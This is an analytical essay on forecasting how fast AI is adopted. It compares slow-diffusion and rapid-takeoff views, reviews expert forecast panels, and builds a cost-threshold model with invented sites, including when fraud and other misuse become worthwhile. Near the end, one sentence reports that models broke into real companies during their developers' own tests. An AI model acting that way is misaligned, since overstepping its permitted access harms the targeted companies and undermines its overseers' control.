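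Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research non-profit. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced. They ask how the delays could be shortened, for example how regulators could speed up clinical trials if AI makes drug discovery faster but trials still take years.

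Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about deployment, so large errors in forecasts of capability don't refute it. They said it would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they also wrote that readers who came to agree with them after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 model might have misunderstood the argument.

Their clearest testable claim is that diffusion will usually remain slow in high-consequence tasks. It would be wrong if, say, most hospitals in several countries let software report common scans without a doctor within two or three years of the software being good enough. Unusually fast productivity growth in many sectors at once would also be evidence against their view. A partial miss would be harder to score, since they gave no probabilities and "decades" is a vague time frame.

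Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan on the slow uptake of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. About a year after their release, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and 7% of paying users used them on a given day. But OpenAI could end that delay overnight by changing the default model, while a company selling software to hospitals can't speed up adoption this way.

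### If AI lowers its own integration costs

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) uses the same hospitals to make the opposing case. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the speed of adoption. A hospital that bought a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, train its doctors and hire people to connect the predictor to its records. A doctor with a ChatGPT account can skip all of that, and the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It concludes that AI is "near-trivial to integrate" because it is general and in some ways like a human colleague.

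It also names the users who matter most: AI companies, governments and armed forces. It concedes that factories and robots face more barriers.

The doctors' example supports only part of this. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot has adopted AI, but the hospital still pays the doctor to decide and is responsible for the decision. Aggressive users determine how fast everyone adopts only where cautious users lose business to them. A software company that ignores AI may lose customers within a year, but a hospital that waits for better evidence probably won't lose many patients.

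In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further and calls diffusion an excuse people make when a model can't do something. Employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, although hiring people is slow and risky. An AI model can read a company's files in minutes, and once one copy has proved reliable, the employer can add more. Patel reasons that if models could do the work, companies would adopt them faster than they hire people.

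Patel's experience fits this. He has tried for years to hand simple text jobs to language models, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and still hires people for them. The models do the job about 70% as well as he wants and don't improve with his feedback the way an employee does. No lawyer or procurement office is stopping him, so the obstacle must be capability. But the comparison with hiring leaves out the contracts, licences, insurance and courts that employers already have for dealing with people. Medicare, for example, has a rule for paying a radiologist but none for paying software that replaces one.

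Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. He says individual developers and start-ups adopt Anthropic's coding tool many months before large companies, which must first get it through legal and security checks and explain it to thousands of staff. Once a model has the ability he expects, he thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might follow in one or two years, or possibly five.

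One of his old forecasts shows how a prediction about ability can come true without the expected results. In 2023 he told Patel that within three years a person might talk to an AI for an hour and find it hard to tell from a well-educated human. Patel thinks this was right, but had assumed that such a system would automate much of white-collar work. The forecast described how AI would seem in conversation and did not name any job it would be able to do.

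The claim about integration costs would be in doubt if AI agents became good at installing and configuring software but large organisations still took as long to adopt them as they took to adopt earlier software. The AI Futures Project also expected AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, so by about 2035. There would be earlier evidence against that forecast if AI companies gave most of their research to agents and still made progress at the old rate.

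### If older technologies are a poor guide

Some people think the slow spread of electric motors and the recent underestimates settle little, because advanced AI would be a different kind of technology. They expect that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, and that this will produce systems far more capable than any person, which will change the world very shortly after they arrive. The old delays would then be irrelevant, because they were mostly the time people needed to redesign factories, rewrite rules and learn new habits, and a superintelligent system could do much of that work itself. Williams (2026) summarises this view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* and thinks it would be wrong to dismiss it.

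In *AI is not normal technology* (2026), the Substack writer oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's case for the slower forecast wrongly moves from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies, and from there to the conclusion that AI is normal. The objection is sound as far as it goes, since both views predict gradual effects at first. For the same reason, the gradual effects so far don't support the more dramatic view either.

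The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's effects on jobs have been slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but he thinks earlier technologies are of little use for predicting dangers that come from abilities even the developers didn't foresee.

This view is hard to test because any ordinary year before superintelligence is compatible with it. Its supporters could fix this by naming a point after which normal delays would be evidence against it. One suitable marker is the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, suggests for a different purpose. If, five years after AI companies passed that point, hospitals and tax offices were still adopting AI at the speed they adopted earlier software, the old record would look like a good guide.

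### Forecasts that are still open

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median expert expects people to do 18% of American work hours with help from generative AI in 2030, and the median member of the public expects 10%. The share was 4.1% in November 2024 and 5.7% in the figure used to resolve the panel's 2025 question. If it keeps rising by 1.6 points a year, it will reach about 14% by the end of 2030, and if it keeps growing by 40% a year, it will reach 31%. The experts' 18% lies between the two, so it doesn't assume unusual growth.

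However, TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that economists at the St. Louis Fed put the share at 5.2% in January and February 2026. The two figures may come from different surveys, because the bank's FRED Blog describes a steady rise in assisted hours. From 5.2%, adding the same number of points each year gives about 10% by the end of 2030, and growing at the same rate gives about 14%. The starting figure therefore affects the forecast more than any correction for experts' past bias.

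The same report found that 43% of workers used AI at work. If they work average hours, they use AI for about 12% of that time on average (5.2 / 43), or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week. For AI's share of all work hours to reach 18% with 60% of workers using it, each user would need to average 12 hours a week. That is far more than occasional use, and many employers would have to redesign jobs to make it possible. The forecast is therefore a better test of how fast organisations change than the 2025 question was.

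The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. Most of the growth in use to 2030 will therefore have to come from more workers using AI within each occupation, and from each of them using it more.

The panel's forecast for self-driving cars needs a different adjustment. The median expert expects them to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the median superforecaster expects 8%. To reach 20%, the share must double every year for six years. An office worker can start using a chatbot without anyone's permission, but a robotaxi company needs cars, depots, maps and often permits in every new city. Waymo's fleet has so far grown much more slowly than the company expected, which favours the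 8% forecast.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separate forecasts of AI's capabilities from forecasts of their effects. They surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about three levels that AI might reach by 2030. At the "slow" level, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. At the "moderate" level, it can do almost all of those that take five days. At the "rapid" level, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but the survey asked respondents to keep in mind that rules and integration problems might still delay its use.

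Economists gave an average probability of 61.4% to moderate or rapid AI progress. The median respondent in every group still expected the economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with a typical medium-run baseline of 2.0%. Even in the rapid case, economists forecast growth of 3.5% and expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute only about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

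They also found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about when it would arrive. This limits how much the record of underestimated test scores should change these forecasts. Because 2.5% and 3.5% are only one point apart, raising the probability of rapid progress by 20 percentage points would add only a little over 0.2 points to expected growth. The 3.5% forecast for rapid progress matters much more, and a believer in imminent superintelligence would reject it. The economists relied partly on how earlier general-purpose technologies had affected growth, and no resolved forecast shows whether that is a good guide if progress is rapid.

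### Why "later" is the wrong correction

Adding a few years to every date would not reliably improve forecasts, even though Hinton's was too early. It would have improved General Motors' robotaxi forecast but worsened forecasts of mathematics, coding tests and company revenue, which already predicted dates that were too late. Rodney Brooks corrected for the hype about self-driving cars in 2018, and one of his dates was about eight years too late.

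In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030. The limit at that success rate had just reached 3.1-hour tasks, so getting to eight hours takes about 1.4 more doublings, and a mid-2030 date allows three years for each. But that limit had doubled from 1.5 hours while the survey was open. Although one doubling doesn't establish a trend, adding further delay to the experts' date would be a correction in the wrong direction.

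The correction should depend on the question:

| Forecast | Usual recent error | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI tests | Too low | Extend the measured trend, as a rate and not as points per year |
| Revenue and casual use | Too low | Extend recent growth, after checking the starting figure |
| Regular use in licensed or physical work | Too early | Add a delay from similar deployments |
| Benefit in a particular workplace | Often too high, sometimes too low | Run a trial before relying on the forecast |
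| Public alarm | Too high | Stay close to the no-change forecast |

Most rows of this table are based on a few results, many of them from one period of fast progress in 2024 and 2025, so the adjustments could change after a year of slower progress.

Planning cautiously is also different from forecasting a later date. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had to decide in early 2026 how much computing power to have in 2027, and that it would go bankrupt if it bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue but earned $800 billion. So he planned for less revenue than he thought possible, without changing his view of when it was likely to come. A forecaster who predicts a later date to allow for such a risk will mislead people who face different risks.

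### A method and an invented case

The record suggests dating the technology, the delay and the order of sites separately:

1. Extend the measured error rate on the actual task, and note when it falls low enough to be useful.
2. Work out for each candidate site how low is low enough, using the adoption threshold.
3. Add the time that similar sites took to adopt a tool once it was worth having.

Suppose an AI agent reads letters from customers and sends replies without a person rewriting them. On a realistic test, it made a serious mistake in 16% of letters at the end of 2024, 8% a year later and 4% at the end of 2026. If the error rate keeps halving every year, it will be 2% at the end of 2027 and about 0.12% at the end of 2031.

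In the threshold model, a site adopts if *n*(*v* − *pL*) is greater than *F*, so the highest error rate it can accept is (*v* − *F*/*n*) / *L*. All figures below are invented.

| | Online shop | City parking office | Pension fund | Law firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters per year, *n* | 400,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 3,000 |
| Saving per letter, *v* | $3 | $12 | $30 | $60 |
| Cost of an error, *L* | $30 | $200 | $1,400 | $5,000 |
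| Yearly integration cost, *F* | $300,000 | $360,000 | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| Highest acceptable error rate | 7.5% | 3% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Worth adopting by the end of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2031 |
| The same if *F* were zero | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |

The order in which sites adopt depends on their own figures, and the error trend determines the dates. If errors halved every six months, the law firm's date would move from 2031 to 2029, but the shop would still adopt first. If the error rate stopped falling at 2%, the pension fund and the law firm would never adopt.

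The last row assumes that agents do all of the integration for free. The law firm would then adopt three years earlier and the other sites one year earlier, because the firm has few letters over which to spread a fixed cost. But the firm would still have to wait for an error rate below 1.2%, since free integration wouldn't reduce the cost of a wrong letter.

The next step is to estimate the delay from a site with the same kind of approval, payment and liability, even if the technology was different. For the shop, Amodei's account of large companies suggests a year or two. For the pension fund, a better parallel is radiology, where 55% of American hospitals used AI to help interpret images eight years after the release of CheXNet, the pneumonia model. But eight years is the delay for a typical hospital, and the first ones started much earlier. It also includes time when the software was too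 narrow or unreliable to be worth buying, which step 2 already counts.

Allowing for the delay at each site, regular use would begin in 2027–28 at the shop (a delay of one to two years), 2029–32 at the parking office (two to five years), 2031–36 at the pension fund (three to eight years) and 2032–34 at the law firm (one to three years). The law firm might start before the pension fund even though the agent becomes worthwhile there three years later. A forecaster should say so rather than present a firm ranking of the four sites.

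The method treats each site as one decision-maker, a flaw that better figures would not fix. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in the working paper behind the St. Louis Fed's report, found that exposure scores explain only about half of the variation in AI use across workers, and that some people use AI for more tasks than others who do similar work. A forecaster could rank the four organisations correctly and still miss the law firm's junior staff, who may have been using a chatbot since 2023.

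### Who pays for the errors

Harmful uses of a tool can become worthwhile at a different time from beneficial ones, because the user may pay neither for integration nor for mistakes. Suppose a fraudster uses the same letter-writing agent through a $20 monthly account. Integration costs $240 a year, and a clumsy letter that nobody answers costs almost nothing, so *pL* is close to zero. If one letter in 5,000 brings in $1,000, each letter brings in 20 cents on average, and 1,200 letters a year cover the $240. The fraud would already have covered its cost at the 2024 error rate of 16%, two years before the agent was worth using at the shop.

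A careless user is in a similar position. A junior lawyer at the firm saves $60 of time on each letter, has no integration costs, and might expect to suffer only $500 of the $5,000 that a bad letter costs. The lawyer can therefore accept an error rate of 12%, compared with 0.2% for the firm, so the agent was worth using by the end of 2025, six years earlier than for the firm. At that year's 8% error rate, each unchecked letter costs the firm and its clients an average of $360 that the lawyer doesn't pay. Lawyers have already had to apologise to courts for citing cases that a chatbot invented. These apologies are better evidence of where harm comes first than of how quickly AI spreads, which is what the AI Futures Project uses them to show.

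Kapoor and Narayanan make the same distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They expect slow effects on jobs because organisations adopt slowly, but they note that attackers don't face that delay. Their forecast of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They single out schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. These places also have high integration costs, so they will probably be slow to adopt AI for defence as well as for their ordinary work.

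A forecaster looking for early harm should therefore leave out the organisational delay and ask who could use the tool alone, what they would gain, and who would bear the consequences of mistakes. Cheap access isn't enough to cause early harm. People who wanted to mislead voters in 2024 could already make crude fakes for little money, so AI gave them little extra benefit. Pupils who wanted fake nudes of classmates, however, had no easy way to make them before AI.

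The RAND analysts similarly recommend that policymakers match the timing of action to the evidence. Safety and security measures would respond to what AI can do, and workforce measures to changes in the labour market. In the letter example, the fraud team at the pension fund would have to act in 2024, while the managers who plan its staffing could wait for the first results from the shop.

### Biology as a counter-case

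Biological attacks don't fit this pattern, because the attacker also has to do the work of integration. Kapoor and Narayanan list the steps that remain after AI has supplied the information: obtaining materials, getting access to special equipment and applying unwritten practical know-how. These steps are all part of *F*, which someone planning a single attack can't spread over thousands of uses as a fraudster can. Errors could also get the attacker infected or arrested. The result of Active Site's trial with novices is what one would expect if hands-on skill were the main barrier.

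Under the threshold model, biological attacks therefore come well after fraud. That isn't a reason to prepare for them later, because one attack could do more damage than years of fraud, and the barrier may fall if AI gets better at coaching people through practical work. A group with a trained biologist and a laboratory has already covered most of *F*. The trial tested novices, so it doesn't show how much AI would help such a group.

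Governments can also raise *F* on purpose. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would work whether or not the attacker used AI. Few such measures would stop a fraudster who needs only an email address, so defenders against fraud have to work on *v* instead, for example by delaying large payments until somebody confirms them by telephone.

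### Applying the method to 2022

The method can be tested on what people knew in the autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. GitHub's Copilot was already suggesting code to programmers, and OpenAI's customers were using GPT-3 to write text. Checking existing products would have been a better way to judge what was feasible than asking the AI researchers surveyed that year, who thought AI was still years away from writing simple Python code.

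The threshold would have put code suggestions near the top, since a programmer could install the tool in minutes and run the code to find mistakes. Everyday writing would also have ranked high, because people read a draft before sending it. Customer service would have come next, because a company has to connect the software to its accounts. Legal briefs and unaided scan reading would have been near the bottom. Later records of AI use broadly agree with this order, but not with Frey and Osborne's list, which had software developers and writers among the safest jobs.

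The method would also have made some bad errors. A forecaster would probably have ranked hospital notes low because mistakes in medical records are dangerous, yet 73% of American hospitals used AI note-taking tools by 2025. More than 70% of ChatGPT messages in 2025 were unrelated to work, and a formula based on savings per use does not obviously account for homework, advice or company. It would not have led anyone to predict that lonely teenagers would use chatbot companions. The method would also have predicted dates poorly, because there was no usage trend to extend and the nearest comparison, the expert systems of the 1980s, would have suggested years of disappointment.

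A forecast based on this record would have predicted harm from fraudulent messages and fake sexual images, which were cheap to make and hurt somebody other than the maker. Predicting the fake images wouldn't have needed much foresight, since Deeptrace had published its count of deepfake pornography in 2019. The forecast would not have predicted that models would break into real companies during their developers' own tests.

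Anyone who runs this exercise in 2026 already knows the outcomes, and the model is flexible enough to fit them. A forecaster can now easily decide that errors in medical notes do little harm because a doctor signs every note, but someone in 2022 could have argued the opposite. The list of uses to rank also reflects hindsight, since it includes the ones that became important. Only a few of the inputs were plain facts at the time, such as the price of an account and the existence of automatic tests for code.

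A fair test would need forecasters to publish their estimates of *n*, *v*, *p*, *L* and *F* for real sites before any of the sites adopt, along with the order of adoption they imply and a range of dates. With four sites, a random guess would get the whole order right one time in 24. With twenty, a high rank correlation would be much harder to attribute to luck, and the forecasters could compare the accuracy of their order with that of one based on exposure scores alone.
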